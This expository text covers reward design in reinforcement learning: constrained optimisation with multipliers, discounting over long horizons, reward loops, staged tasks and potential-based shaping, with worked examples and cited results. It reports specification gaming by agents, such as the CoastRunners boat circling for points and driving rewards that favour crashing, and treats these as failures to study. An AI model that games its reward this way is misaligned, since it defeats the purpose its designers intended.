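A common way to solve such problems uses Lagrange multipliers. Each constraint gets its own multiplier λ, and the agent trains on the main reward minus each cost times its multiplier. At any given moment, this is just another weighted sum. The difference is that the algorithm sets the weights. After each batch of experience, it compares the measured cost with the threshold and updates the multiplier, where η is a step size:

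λ ← max(0, λ + η × (measured cost − threshold))

For example, suppose the limit on time in lava is 1%, η is 10 and λ starts at 0.2. If the agent spends 6% of its time in lava, λ rises by 0.5 to 0.7, and training continues with the higher penalty. If time in lava then drops to 0.5%, λ falls by 0.05 to 0.65, and the main reward counts for relatively more. When this works, λ settles at a level where the agent just meets the limit, or at zero if the agent would have stayed within the limit without a penalty.

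So the designer sets the limit for each constraint, and the algorithm looks for the multiplier that enforces it. *Physical-Risk-Aware Decentralized Agents for Constrained Vehicle Communications* (2026) calls these multipliers "prices". To compare them with fixed penalties, the researchers tried four settings of the fixed weights for 250 episodes on a single random seed and kept one. Four settings is a small search, and such a comparison depends heavily on how thoroughly someone has looked for good fixed weights.

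*Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?* (2026), a case study of heating and cooling control, shows how similar the two approaches are. Its fixed reward gives violations of the service requirement a weight of 0.6, and its Lagrangian version multiplies this weighted term by λ, so the two rewards are identical when λ = 1.

### Thresholds as frequencies

A threshold can be as hard to choose as a weight if the cost is in unfamiliar units. Roy and colleagues mention earlier research in which the experimenters had to train an unconstrained agent first, just to learn what range of costs was normal. They avoid this with indicator costs, which equal 1 on each step where the agent shows a particular behaviour and 0 otherwise. The average of an indicator cost is the share of steps on which the behaviour occurs, so the designer can state the threshold as a frequency.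 They used these thresholds in the arena and in OpenWorld, a larger environment:

| Event | Limit in the arena | Limit in OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking at the marker | At most 10% of steps | At most 10% of steps |
| Off the ground | At most 40% | At most 40% |
| In lava | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
| Below minimum energy | At most 1% | At most 1% |
| Above the speed limit | At most 1% | Not used |
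| Reaching the goal | At least 99% of episodes | At least 80% of episodes |

Indicator costs are also easy to reverse. To require a behaviour instead of forbidding it, the designer swaps the 0 and the 1. Flipping the sign of an ordinary penalty is riskier, because an agent that receives a bonus at every step may delay finishing the episode, while one that receives a penalty at every step may try to end it early.

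### Results with one to five constraints

Roy and colleagues first imposed each of the five behavioural limits separately in the arena. The agent learned to do the task within each limit, although the lava limit again made the task much harder than the jumping limit did. Then they imposed all five together and trained the agent for 10 million steps. It obeyed the limits but failed completely at navigation, because it had settled on a trivial behaviour that was hard to leave without breaking some limit on the way.

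Roy and colleagues made two changes to the method. The first deals with multipliers that grow too large. In one test, the agent spent 7.5 million steps under an impossible constraint, never touching the ground, and another 2.5 million under a feasible limit. The ordinary multiplier kept rising until the agent's value estimates diverged and its performance collapsed. They prevented this by making all the weights, including the main reward's, add up to 1.

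But this normalization leaves little weight for the main reward while the agent is still breaking several limits. If the multipliers add up to 0.95, the main reward has a weight of only 0.05. The second change therefore made success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach the goal in 99% of episodes. With this addition, the agent learned to navigate while respecting all five limits.

Learning was much faster when the main reward's weight was set to either its own value or the success constraint's multiplier, whichever was larger. Roy and colleagues call this arrangement a bootstrap constraint. If the multiplier were 0.4 in the example above, the main reward's weight would rise from 0.05 to 0.4. This helps because success is a sparse signal, whereas the main reward gives the agent feedback whenever it moves closer to the goal.

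The full method also worked with a different learning algorithm. It worked in OpenWorld too, a map about 30,000 times the agent's size, with buildings, tunnels and pads that launch the agent into the air. The agent had four behavioural limits there and needed up to 50 million steps.

These results are much better than those of the grid search, which failed with only three requirements. The comparison isn't exact, because the constrained agents with five limits trained for more than three times as many steps and had the additional success constraint. Like the agents in the grid search, the constrained agent is training on a weighted sum at any given moment. Good fixed weights may have existed between the values on the grid, or the weights may have to change as the agent learns. Either way, the designer benefits because the algorithm adjusts the weights within a single run.

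### What the designer still has to decide

The designer still has to choose the constraints. An indicator cost needs a program that detects the behaviour, which is easy to write for lava in a game but hard for inconsiderate driving. The method also does nothing about requirements that nobody lists. If the engineers forget to prohibit driving on the shoulder, the constraints won't discourage it.

*Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs* (2026) distinguishes norms, which are conditions to fulfil, from values, which are objectives to pursue. It warns that formal constraints may be incomplete, misinterpreted or out of date, and can rule out some very good behaviour. Someone therefore has to keep checking whether the constraints still serve their purpose.

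Thresholds stated as frequencies are easy to understand but also easy to misread. Roy and colleagues measure each frequency over a whole batch of experience, so with episodes of equal length, an agent could meet the 1% limit by spending every hundredth episode entirely in lava. In the heating study, the multiplier likewise limits the average violation, not the violation at each step. The study also tests a stricter method, called projection, which uses a model to predict whether an action would break the requirement and, if so, changes the action before it takes effect. The multiplier does not need such a model.

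Suppose the designer in the vehicle example requires an average safety score of at least 4. The balanced policy meets this requirement, but a vehicle that is cautious on 40% of trips and fast on the rest does better, because it also averages 4 on safety and its average speed is 6. To get the balanced policy, the designer has to count the trips that score below 4 on safety and set the limit on that count to zero.

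The limits also apply only to the finished agent, not during training. Roy and colleagues deliberately let the agent break them while it learns, and the success constraint works partly by encouraging the agent to go through forbidden behaviour to reach better behaviour. This is harmless in a video game, but a physical robot trained this way could damage itself or injure someone.

Finally, the designer has to write the main reward. Roy's later thesis describes constraints as one of several tools for specifying rewards, none of which suits every application. The best results in the arena came from combining the success constraint with a dense reward for getting closer to the tile. That reward was easy to write because distance to the tile is a fair measure of progress, but many tasks have no such measure.

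## Why does a long horizon make reward design harder?

The horizon is the number of steps over which actions and rewards matter. When a task has no obvious measure of progress, the designer can still reward the agent for finishing, which often works for short tasks. In a long task, the agent may have to take thousands of actions before that reward arrives, and any smaller rewards the designer adds along the way accumulate over all those steps.

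### Finding success by chance

Suppose a task requires 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options. One mistake ends the attempt, and only completing the task earns a reward. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Until its first success, every attempt has a return of zero and the agent learns nothing. Each additional choice doubles the expected number of attempts. If the designer could reward each correct choice separately, the agent could learn them one by one, in about 40 tries total.

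Some common exploration methods can do even worse. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value, but with a small probability ε it picks an action at random. If ε is 0.1 and there are two actions, it takes the lower-rated one 5% of the time. An agent that rates the wrong action higher at all 20 choices would succeed about once in 10²⁶ attempts. *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also warns that this kind of exploration is unlikely to find a reward at the end of a long, specific path.

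But length alone doesn't make a reward this hard to find. In the corridor, the agent can undo a wrong move, and a random agent needs 20 steps on average to reach cell 4. In a longer corridor, it would need an average of 420 steps to reach cell 20. If every wrong move sent it back to the start, it would need an average of 30 steps to reach cell 4 and about 2.1 million to reach cell 20.

Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, make a similar distinction mathematically. They call a reward spatially sparse if few actions earn it, and temporally sparse if it arrives only after a long sequence of actions. In their model, an agent chooses a series of velocities and then receives a reward that depends mostly on how close it ends up to a target. Learning time grows exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the square of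 the agent's initial distance from the target. By their formula, an agent that starts six target widths away takes roughly 100,000 times as long to learn as one that starts three widths away, where the width includes an allowance for the agent's random exploration. The number of time steps doesn't affect this slowdown. The late reward only adds a shorter second phase, in which the agent already reaches the target and learns to take a straighter path.

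A long horizon is most damaging when mistakes are hard to undo. In the model, a later move can cancel an early mistake because only the sum of the velocities determines where the agent ends up. When a task instead consists of 20 all-or-nothing choices, each additional choice makes successful sequences rarer, and a longer task is also spatially sparser.

Designers can also change where training episodes start. *Bidirectional Voronoi-biased Exploration Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that starts some episodes near the goal and gradually moves their starting points further away. Other episodes begin at the usual start, with easy goals that gradually get harder. The agent can then learn from a sparse reward without demonstrations or shaping, though the training environment has to allow episodes to start mid-task.

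### Discounting distant goals

Even after an agent has found the goal, it may have little reason to go back. With a γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 after 1,000 steps is worth 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, at the start. A penalty of 0.001 per step, perhaps for energy use, adds up to about 0.1 over the same period after discounting. If the agent can avoid the penalty by standing still, that is the optimal policy. The reward would have to be about 2,300 to make the trip worthwhile. A designer who looked only at the undiscounted penalty for the trip, which is 1, might set the reward at 100 and expect that to be plenty.

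Knox advises designers to calculate how quickly a reward loses its value. The table shows this calculation for a car that chooses an action every 100 milliseconds.

| γ | Time until 10% of the value is left | Until 1% is left | Until 0.1% is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.2 seconds | 4.4 seconds | 6.6 seconds |
| 0.99 | 23 seconds | 46 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 0.999 | 230 seconds | 460 seconds | 690 seconds |

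Deep reinforcement learning usually uses a γ of 0.99 or less, so a collision more than a minute ahead has almost no effect on the car's choices. The times in the table also depend on the length of a step. If the car chose actions twice as often with the same γ, every time would halve.

Changing the discount factor γ can change the optimal policy even if the rewards stay the same. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small examples. In the first, the agent chooses between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 200 four steps later. The later reward is worth 200γ⁴, so it is better only if γ is above about 0.47. In the second, the agent chooses between 10 now and a gain of 50 after one step followed by a loss of 50 after two. The gain and loss together are worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only if γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. If γ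 is lower, discounting shrinks the gain too much, and if it is higher, the loss cancels most of the gain.

Knox therefore separates the task's discount factor from the learning algorithm's. For tasks that end, Knox recommends no discounting in the task, because people do not discount when they judge outcomes and discounted returns are hard to interpret. The algorithm may still need a lower discount factor to learn stably, but it then optimizes something slightly different from the task's objective.

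The best γ for the algorithm also varies with the rewards. Samiei and colleagues trained agents to collect 40 items in a grid, using ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1. The best value was 0.938 when the items lay close together and 0.969 when they were more scattered. In another task, where a large reward disappeared after a time limit, the best value was 0.992. A γ of 1 was not best in any of the three tasks, so designers can't solve the problem just by turning off discounting.

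### Small rewards that add up

Booth and colleagues describe replacing sparse rewards with dense ones as common practice. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) found reward shaping in 13 of 19 publications on self-driving cars. The added rewards may look negligible at any one step, but they can change when ending the episode gives the agent more total reward than continuing.

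Suppose the designer of the corridor adds a bonus of 0.2 for every step, perhaps to reward the agent for staying undamaged. Walking straight to cell 4 now gives a return of about 1.42, of which 0.69 comes from the bonus. An agent that never finishes collects 0.2 per step forever, for a return of 0.2/(1 − 0.9), or 2.0. The optimal policy is therefore to stay out of cell 4.

Loitering becomes optimal once the bonus exceeds (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.11 in the corridor. This threshold falls to about 0.01 when γ is 0.99 and about 0.001 when γ is 0.999. Raising γ to make distant goals count for more therefore also lets a smaller bonus outweigh them.

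Penalties can have the opposite effect. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 1, there is no discounting, and the agent can end the episode early by crashing, which adds a penalty of 10. Crashing on the first move then gives a total penalty of 11. If the goal is four moves away, reaching it gives a total of 4, so the agent does better by reaching the goal. If the goal is 20 moves away, reaching it gives a total of 20, so under the same reward function the agent does better by crashing immediately.

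As Knox points out, adding a constant to every reward is safe only if all possible episodes from a given state have the same length. In the 200-step world with food and water, an extra 0.2 per step would raise every policy's return equally. In most tasks that end in success or failure, episodes vary in length.

In a long episode, rewards given at every step can also add up to more than a penalty the agent receives only once. Knox and colleagues took nine published reward functions for driving and compared a car that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine gave the crashing car the higher return. One of the seven gives up to 1 per step for speed and subtracts 10 for a collision, so eleven steps at top speed more than offset the crash.

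They then calculated how often a car could crash under each reward function before it would score higher by staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, they roughly estimated, driving would still score higher for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. One of the others was for a racing game, where such a standard doesn't apply, but the rest were meant for ordinary driving.

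One defence of these small penalties is that a realistic penalty could lead an agent early in training into the inaction trap. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen but argue that the task definition should not depend on how well the agent currently drives. They suggest choosing the correct penalty first, then starting training with a smaller one and raising it as the agent improves. Designers can easily miss that a penalty is too small because each reward looks sensible by itself and, according to Knox, even experts reason poorly about how rewards accumulate.

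### Rewards that the agent can collect again

The agent that paced between cells 2 and 3 of the corridor kept undoing its progress and earning the same reward again. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported an early case of this problem in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. They trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

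Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives an example without discounting. An agent loses 1 for each move and receives 100 for reaching the goal, and the designer adds 3 for each move in the right direction. A loop of one step forward and one step back earns 1, so 100 loops earn as much as reaching the goal. Raising the reward for the goal doesn't help unless there is a time limit, because the agent can always do more loops first. The designer can instead subtract 3 for each step back, so that the added rewards cancel out over a loop. This is an instance of potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proposed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*.

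The best-known case is a boat race that OpenAI described in *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the game CoastRunners, players are supposed to finish the course quickly, but they score points by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI trained an agent using the score as its reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets repeatedly, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet its average score was 20% higher than that of human players.

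Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, explain the boat race as a case of bad shaping, in which a reward for hitting targets changed the optimal policy. This describes the effect well, but OpenAI did not add the targets to an existing reward for finishing. The researchers used the game's score because they assumed it reflected success in the race, and for people who follow the course, it probably does track progress reasonably well. So a designer can end up with a reward loop without deciding to shape the reward, by adopting a convenient measure that someone else built.

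Some loopholes are less obvious. Knox and colleagues found no spectacular failures in the driving publications, perhaps because researchers had noticed them during testing and adjusted the rewards. But they found a racing agent whose reward encouraged it to stay in the middle of the track, which kept it from taking the fastest line. To check for such problems, they suggest taking a recorded episode, changing it just enough to remove the undesirable behaviour, and calculating the return for both versions. If the original has the higher return, the reward function probably contains a loophole.

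### Objectives that pay at different rates

In tasks with several objectives, some rewards may arrive at every step and others only at the end. Suppose a robot earns 1 per step for speed over 1,000 steps, and up to 1,000 at the end for having avoided damage. Both objectives can total 1,000, but with a discount factor γ of 0.99, the speed rewards are worth about 100 at the start and the damage reward at most about 0.04. Even without discounting, the robot gets immediate feedback on how each action affects speed, but only a single number at the end for the combined effect of all 1,000 actions on damage.

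Van der Knaap, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PRISM* with four simulated robots that each had several objectives. They withheld the reward for one objective during the episode and gave the total at the end. The agents then tended to neglect that objective and improve at the others.

The researchers measured the damage by hypervolume, which describes the range of trade-offs an agent has learned. With two objectives, each policy's results are a point on a chart with one objective on each axis. The hypervolume is the area containing every result that at least one policy equals or beats, down to a fixed reference point. In one set of tests, making an objective extremely sparse reduced the hypervolume by 20 to 40%. The table gives the averages from the main comparison, which had ten trials per robot.

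| Robot | All rewards at every step | One reward only at the end | One reward only at the end, with PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (×10⁷) | 1.30 | 0.84 | 1.58 |
| Walker (×10⁴) | 4.21 | 3.34 | 4.77 |
| Half-cheetah (×10⁴) | 1.70 | 0.97 | 2.25 |
| Swimmer (×10⁴) | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.21 |

Delaying the reward reduced the hypervolume by 43% for the half-cheetah but only 10% for the swimmer. The last column shows the results with a remedy called PRISM. A neural network estimates how much each step contributed to the final sum, using the state, the action and the rewards for the other objectives. Training adjusts the estimates so that they add up to the sum the agent received. The agent then learns from these estimates at every step.

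PRISM matched or beat the agents that had received all their rewards immediately. However, it also trains the robot to respond to mirrored situations with mirrored movements, which the comparison agents weren't trained to do. Performance fell without this training, so better timing of the rewards accounts for only some of the gain. Simply dividing the final sum equally among all the steps worked moderately well.

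The weights in a weighted sum therefore do not fully determine how much each objective influences learning. Two objectives with equal weights and equal totals can still have very different effects if one is rewarded at every step and the other once per episode.

### Too little guidance in the later stages

Many long tasks consist of stages the agent must complete in order. Suppose an untrained agent completes each stage in one attempt out of ten. In 10,000 episodes, it reaches the second stage about 1,000 times and the third about 100 times, and it completes the third about 10 times. It therefore gets the least practice at the end of the task, where the main reward usually is. Later stages also need different guidance. When a robot has to put shoes in a box, moving its hand towards the lid is progress at first, but once the box is open, it should reach for a shoe.

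In *GORDON*, Protopapa, Buoso and colleagues (2026) tested rewards for simulated robot arms on four tasks of this kind, each with two or three stages. One was a dense, hand-written reward for the whole task that used exact information from the simulator. They also wrote a reward for each stage and trained a separate policy on each. Their system, GORDON, learns its rewards from 25 videos of each task, without any record of the robot's commands.

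GORDON turns each video frame into a graph of the objects and the distances between them, leaving out the robot itself. A neural network converts each graph into a list of numbers, so that similar points in the task are close together across videos. The basic reward at each step is the negative distance between the current scene and the average final scene. In the videos, this reward tends to jump when something important changes, such as a shoe going into the box. GORDON uses these jumps to split the videos into stages, then learns a new reward and policy for each stage. During the whole task, it switches policies each time it detects that a stage is complete.

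The table gives success rates averaged over five training runs.

| Task | One hand-written reward, first stage only | One hand-written reward, whole task | Hand-written reward for each stage, whole task | GORDON, whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put an item in a drawer | 100% | 0% | 62.5% | 95.0% |
| Put shoes in a box | 96.2% | 0% | 68.7% | 81.5% |
| Take shoes out of a box | 92.0% | 0% | 41.2% | 56.2% |
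| Empty a container | 20.0% | 0% | 23.8% | 64.8% |

With the single hand-written reward, the robot usually completed the first stage of a task but never the second. Two earlier methods that learn rewards from videos, XIRL and GraphIRL, also scored 0% on all four tasks. With these methods, the robot opened the box for the shoes in 66% and 60% of episodes, respectively, but got no further.

Averaged over the four tasks, GORDON succeeded in 74.4% of episodes, compared with 49.0% for hand-written rewards for each stage. RoboHorizon, which uses a language model to write rewards for each stage, averaged 39.1% in its own paper, but on a different version of the tasks, so the comparison is only approximate.

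The rise from 0% to 49.0% is the clearest evidence that a single reward was the problem, since people wrote both sets of rewards with the same information from the simulator. But dividing the task also changed how the agent trained. Protopapa and colleagues started the training for each stage from situations similar to those at the end of the previous one, so training the later policies didn't depend on the earlier ones succeeding. A motion planner also moved the arm back into position between stages. The experiment doesn't separate the benefits of these changes from the benefit of having a reward for each stage.

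Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. With the hand-written stage rewards, the robot completed the first stage of taking shoes out of a box in 60% of episodes on average, with a standard deviation of 54.8 points. All five runs used the same reward and algorithm, but those figures are possible only if three runs succeeded in every episode and two failed in every episode.

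The form of the reward also mattered within a single stage. Protopapa and colleagues tested three versions of the reward on the task of putting shoes in a box. The robot trained only on the distance to the goal scene opened the box in 86.4% of attempts, but placed the first shoe in only 2.5% and never placed the second. A shoe can be close to its final position without being properly in the box. The robot trained only on a bonus for completing each stage opened the box in 98.8% of attempts and placed the first shoe in 75.0%, but also never placed the second. GORDON combines the distance with a bonus from a learned success detector, and the robot trained on both placed the second shoe in 95.0% of attempts.

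## When do two different reward functions specify the same task?

Designers often write two rewards for the same job, as Protopapa and colleagues did with the distance to the goal scene and the bonus for completing a stage. Whether two rewards specify the same task depends on how strictly we define equivalence. In the strict sense, two reward functions are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order by expected return. In a looser sense, they only need to have the same optimal policies.

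Suppose a robot chooses once between delivering a parcel, taking it back to the depot and dropping it in a river. Rewards of 10, 5 and −100 for these outcomes have the same optimal policy as rewards of 10, −100 and 5, which is to deliver the parcel. But training often misses the optimal policy, and a robot that learns the second-best action instead will take the parcel back to the depot under the first reward function and drop it in the river under the second.

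### Changes that preserve the whole ranking

The simplest way to change a reward function without changing the task is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. This scales every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

A designer can also move reward between the possible results of an action. Suppose the floor between cells 3 and 4 of the corridor is slippery, so that a move right from cell 3 succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent where it is. With the usual reward of 1 for entering cell 4, the move earns 0.8 on average. A reward of 0.8 for trying, whatever the result, has the same average. So does a reward of 0 for succeeding and 4 for slipping, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. In a given environment, a policy's expected return depends only on the average reward for each action in each state, so all three rewards rank all policies the same way.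 Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change S′-redistribution, after the symbol for the next state. The averages match only for the probabilities the designer assumed. If the floor dries and the move always succeeds, the third reward gives the agent nothing for entering cell 4.

The remaining change is potential-based shaping, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to each reward, where the potential Φ can be any function that gives each state a number. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment if and only if some combination of scaling, S′-redistribution and potential-based shaping turns one into the other.

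### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping never changes the optimal policies. The proof adds up the shaping terms along an episode. For three steps through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, the discounted sum is:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it again. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. After N steps, only the two ends remain:

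shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

In an endless task with γ below 1 and a bounded potential, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) shrinks to zero as N grows. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent does not choose its starting state. Shaping therefore changes the expected return of every policy by the same amount, which preserves the ranking of all policies, including which are optimal. By the same argument, the value of any state s falls by Φ(s) under every policy. The value of every action in s also falls by Φ(s), so the differences between actions stay the same.

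The name "potential shaping" comes from physics, where the potential energy a climber gains depends on the heights of the start and end points, not on the path between them. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes this analogy formal. Unlike S′-redistribution, shaping still preserves the optimal policies when the transition probabilities change, because the proof doesn't use them. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) therefore treats shaped rewards as equivalent even when the environment's dynamics change.

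Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse, that if a designer knows nothing about the environment, only potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies for any original reward. To see why, suppose the original reward is zero everywhere and the agent can choose its next state. Every policy is then optimal and must remain so, so the added reward must give every policy the same return from any given state s. If we write this return as −Φ(s), it equals the added reward for moving to the next state s′ plus γ times the return from s′, which is −γΦ(s′). The added reward must therefore be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

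The original version of the converse allows for environments in which any state can lead to any other, including jumps across a map. Jenner and colleagues prove that the converse holds even when the range of possible environments is much narrower. For example, a designer who knows that the environment is a grid, but not where the walls are, still has to use a potential.

### When episodes end

If an episode ends after N steps, γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where and when to finish. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two exits. One earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the other earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with a potential of 0, the shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the exit that earns nothing whenever γ is above about 0.1.

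The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends. Grześ had earlier suggested dropping the shaping term from the final step instead, but then the potentials of the states just before the exits can cause the same problem. If a time limit ends the episode, the potential is set to zero in the state where the agent is at that point, even though that state keeps its usual potential in other episodes.

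A single exit can also cause problems, because the agent may be able to avoid it. If cell 4 of the corridor had a potential of −2 and the other cells 0, the agent would earn 1 − 1.8 = −0.8 for the last step, and its optimal policy would be to never finish.

The requirement that the final state have zero potential is easy to overlook. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) use a language model's estimates of progress as the potential, so that bad estimates can slow learning but cannot change the optimal policies. They checked the theorem on a chain of three states with γ = 0.9. Two moves forward earn a reward of 1 at the end, while the alternative action gives a reward of −0.1 and returns the agent to the start. The same policy was optimal under all four potentials they tried, including one with values 10 to 20 times as large as the rewards.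 But with a potential of 1 in every state, they report an optimal return of 0.71, which includes 0.81 from the final state's potential. Setting that potential to zero would give a return of −0.1. The nonzero final potential did not change the optimal policy in these tests, but a potential of −3 in the final state and 0 elsewhere would have made it better never to finish.

The same condition determines when a designer can safely add a constant to every reward. In an endless task, adding c per step raises every return by c/(1 − γ), which is the same as shaping with a potential of −c/(1 − γ) everywhere. In a task that ends, the potential has to be zero at the end, so the last step needs a different addition. The bonus of 0.2 per step that made loitering optimal in the corridor corresponds to a potential of −2 in cells 0 to 3. With a potential of 0 in cell 4, shaping adds 0.2 to every step except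 the last, and 2 to the last. The total bonus, discounted to the start, is then exactly 2 whether or not the agent ever finishes, so loitering gains the agent nothing.

With γ = 0.9, the corridor's sparse reward of 1 for entering cell 4 and its penalty of 1 per move also rank all policies the same way. Multiplying the sparse reward by 9 and shaping it with a potential of 10 in cells 0 to 3 and 0 in cell 4 turns it into the penalty. Every step before the last then earns 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, and the last earns 9 − 10 = −1. With no discounting, the rankings would differ, because only the penalty would still favour short walks.

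### Two shaped corridors

Any potential that meets the condition on endings is allowed. Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the optimal value of each state. In the corridor, these values are 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for cells 0 to 3, and 0 for cell 4. The table gives the rewards with this potential and with its negative.

| Move | Original reward | Φ = optimal value | Φ = minus the optimal value |
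|---|---|---|---|
| Right from cell 0, 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right from cell 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Left from cell 0 (stays in place) | 0 | −0.073 | 0.073 |
| Left from cell 1 | 0 | −0.154 | 0.154 |
| Left from cell 2 | 0 | −0.171 | 0.171 |
| Left from cell 3 | 0 | −0.190 | 0.190 |

With the optimal value as the potential, every correct move earns 0 and every wrong move earns a negative reward. For example, moving left from cell 1 earns 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.81 = −0.154. Even an agent that looked only one step ahead would therefore act optimally. With the negative potential, every wrong move earns a positive reward, and every correct move except the last earns 0. An agent that looked one step ahead would move left in cells 0, 1 and 2.

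Someone reading the two reward functions might well conclude that they describe opposite tasks. The returns show otherwise:

| Behaviour, starting in cell 0 | Original reward | Φ = optimal value | Φ = minus the optimal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk straight to cell 4 | 0.729 | 0 | 1.458 |
| Step back once on the way | 0.590 | −0.139 | 1.319 |
| Never leave cell 0 | 0 | −0.729 | 0.729 |

Shaping subtracts 0.729 from every return in one case and adds it in the other, so the differences between behaviours are the same in all three columns. Moving right in every cell therefore remains the only optimal policy. The rewards for wrong moves never make up for the delay they cause. In cell 3, for example, moving right earns 2, while moving left earns 0.19 and then at most another 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, for a total of 1.81.

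*Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) notes that using the optimal value as the potential is circular, because a designer who knew the optimal values would not need to train an agent. In practice, designers use a guess as the potential. By the theorem, no guess changes the task, though a bad one can make the task much harder to learn.

### Rewards that share only their optimal policies

With the optimal value as the potential, the four wrong moves earn −0.073, −0.154, −0.171 and −0.190. A designer could replace these with any negative numbers, and moving right would still be optimal, but the ranking of the other policies might change. Under the original reward, standing still in cell 0 and pacing between cells 0 and 1 both have a return of 0. If every move left earns −1 and every move right earns 0, standing still has a return of −10 and pacing has a return of about −4.7.

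Skalse and colleagues describe all the changes to a reward function that preserve the optimal policies in a given environment. The designer picks any number Ψ(s) for each state s to serve as its new optimal value. The expected reward plus γ times the expected Ψ of the next state must then equal Ψ(s) for every optimal action and be less than Ψ(s) for every other action. This is the Bellman equation with the optimal values chosen in advance. In the corridor with −1 for every move left, Ψ is zero in every cell. A designer must know which actions are optimal to use this freedom deliberately, but not to use shaping.

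Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* that some added rewards preserve the optimal policies even though no potential can produce them. An extra −1 for every move left in the corridor is a simple example. It leaves the return of the straight walk unchanged but lowers the return of standing still by 10, while potential-based shaping would change both by the same amount. This is consistent with the converse of the shaping theorem, which is about additions that preserve the optimal policies for every original reward.

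The ADOPS method starts with a bonus for exploring unfamiliar places and adjusts it only where the bonus would change which action is best. The ideal version uses the true optimal values, which a learning agent can only estimate. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with very rare rewards, agents trained with ADOPS did better than those trained with the plain exploration bonus. Earlier methods that preserve the optimal policies had failed to beat the plain bonus there.

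Researchers have also let potentials depend on the agent's action or on time, but this makes it easier to lose the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same. If the potential depends on the action, the designer has to remove it from the learned action values before choosing a policy. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues published a way to convert any reward into a potential that depends on state, action and time. According to Forbes and colleagues, Behboudian and colleagues later showed that this conversion can change the optimal policy.

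### What demonstrations and comparisons can reveal

Since rewards are hard to write, researchers often have a program learn them from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program infers a reward from demonstrations. Other methods ask people which of two episodes is better. If two rewards would produce the same data, we can't tell them apart however much data we collect, and the reward is only partially identifiable. Skalse and Abate (2024) point out in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the 2000 paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning already acknowledged this problem.

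Skalse and colleagues worked out what many kinds of data leave undetermined about the reward function, assuming that the data are unlimited and that the program has a correct model of how people produce them. The table gives some of their results.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot detect |
|---|---|
| Exact return of every possible episode | Shaping with a potential of zero in the starting states |
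| Noisy comparisons of whole episodes | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states |
| Preferences between lotteries over episodes | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of parts of episodes | None that affect possible steps |
| Policy of a noisy expert | Any shaping, and S′-redistribution |
| Policy of a perfect expert who uses every optimal action | Any change that preserves the optimal policies |

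Rewards for impossible steps remain undetermined in every row. Recorded demonstrations by a perfect expert leave even more of the reward undetermined than the last row shows, because they include only the states that the expert visits.

An expert who sometimes makes mistakes gives us more information about the reward function than a perfect one does. The standard models assume that experts make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the frequency of a mistake shows how bad it is. A perfect expert in the corridor always moves right, so its behavior doesn't show whether turning back from cell 3 is worse than turning back from cell 1.

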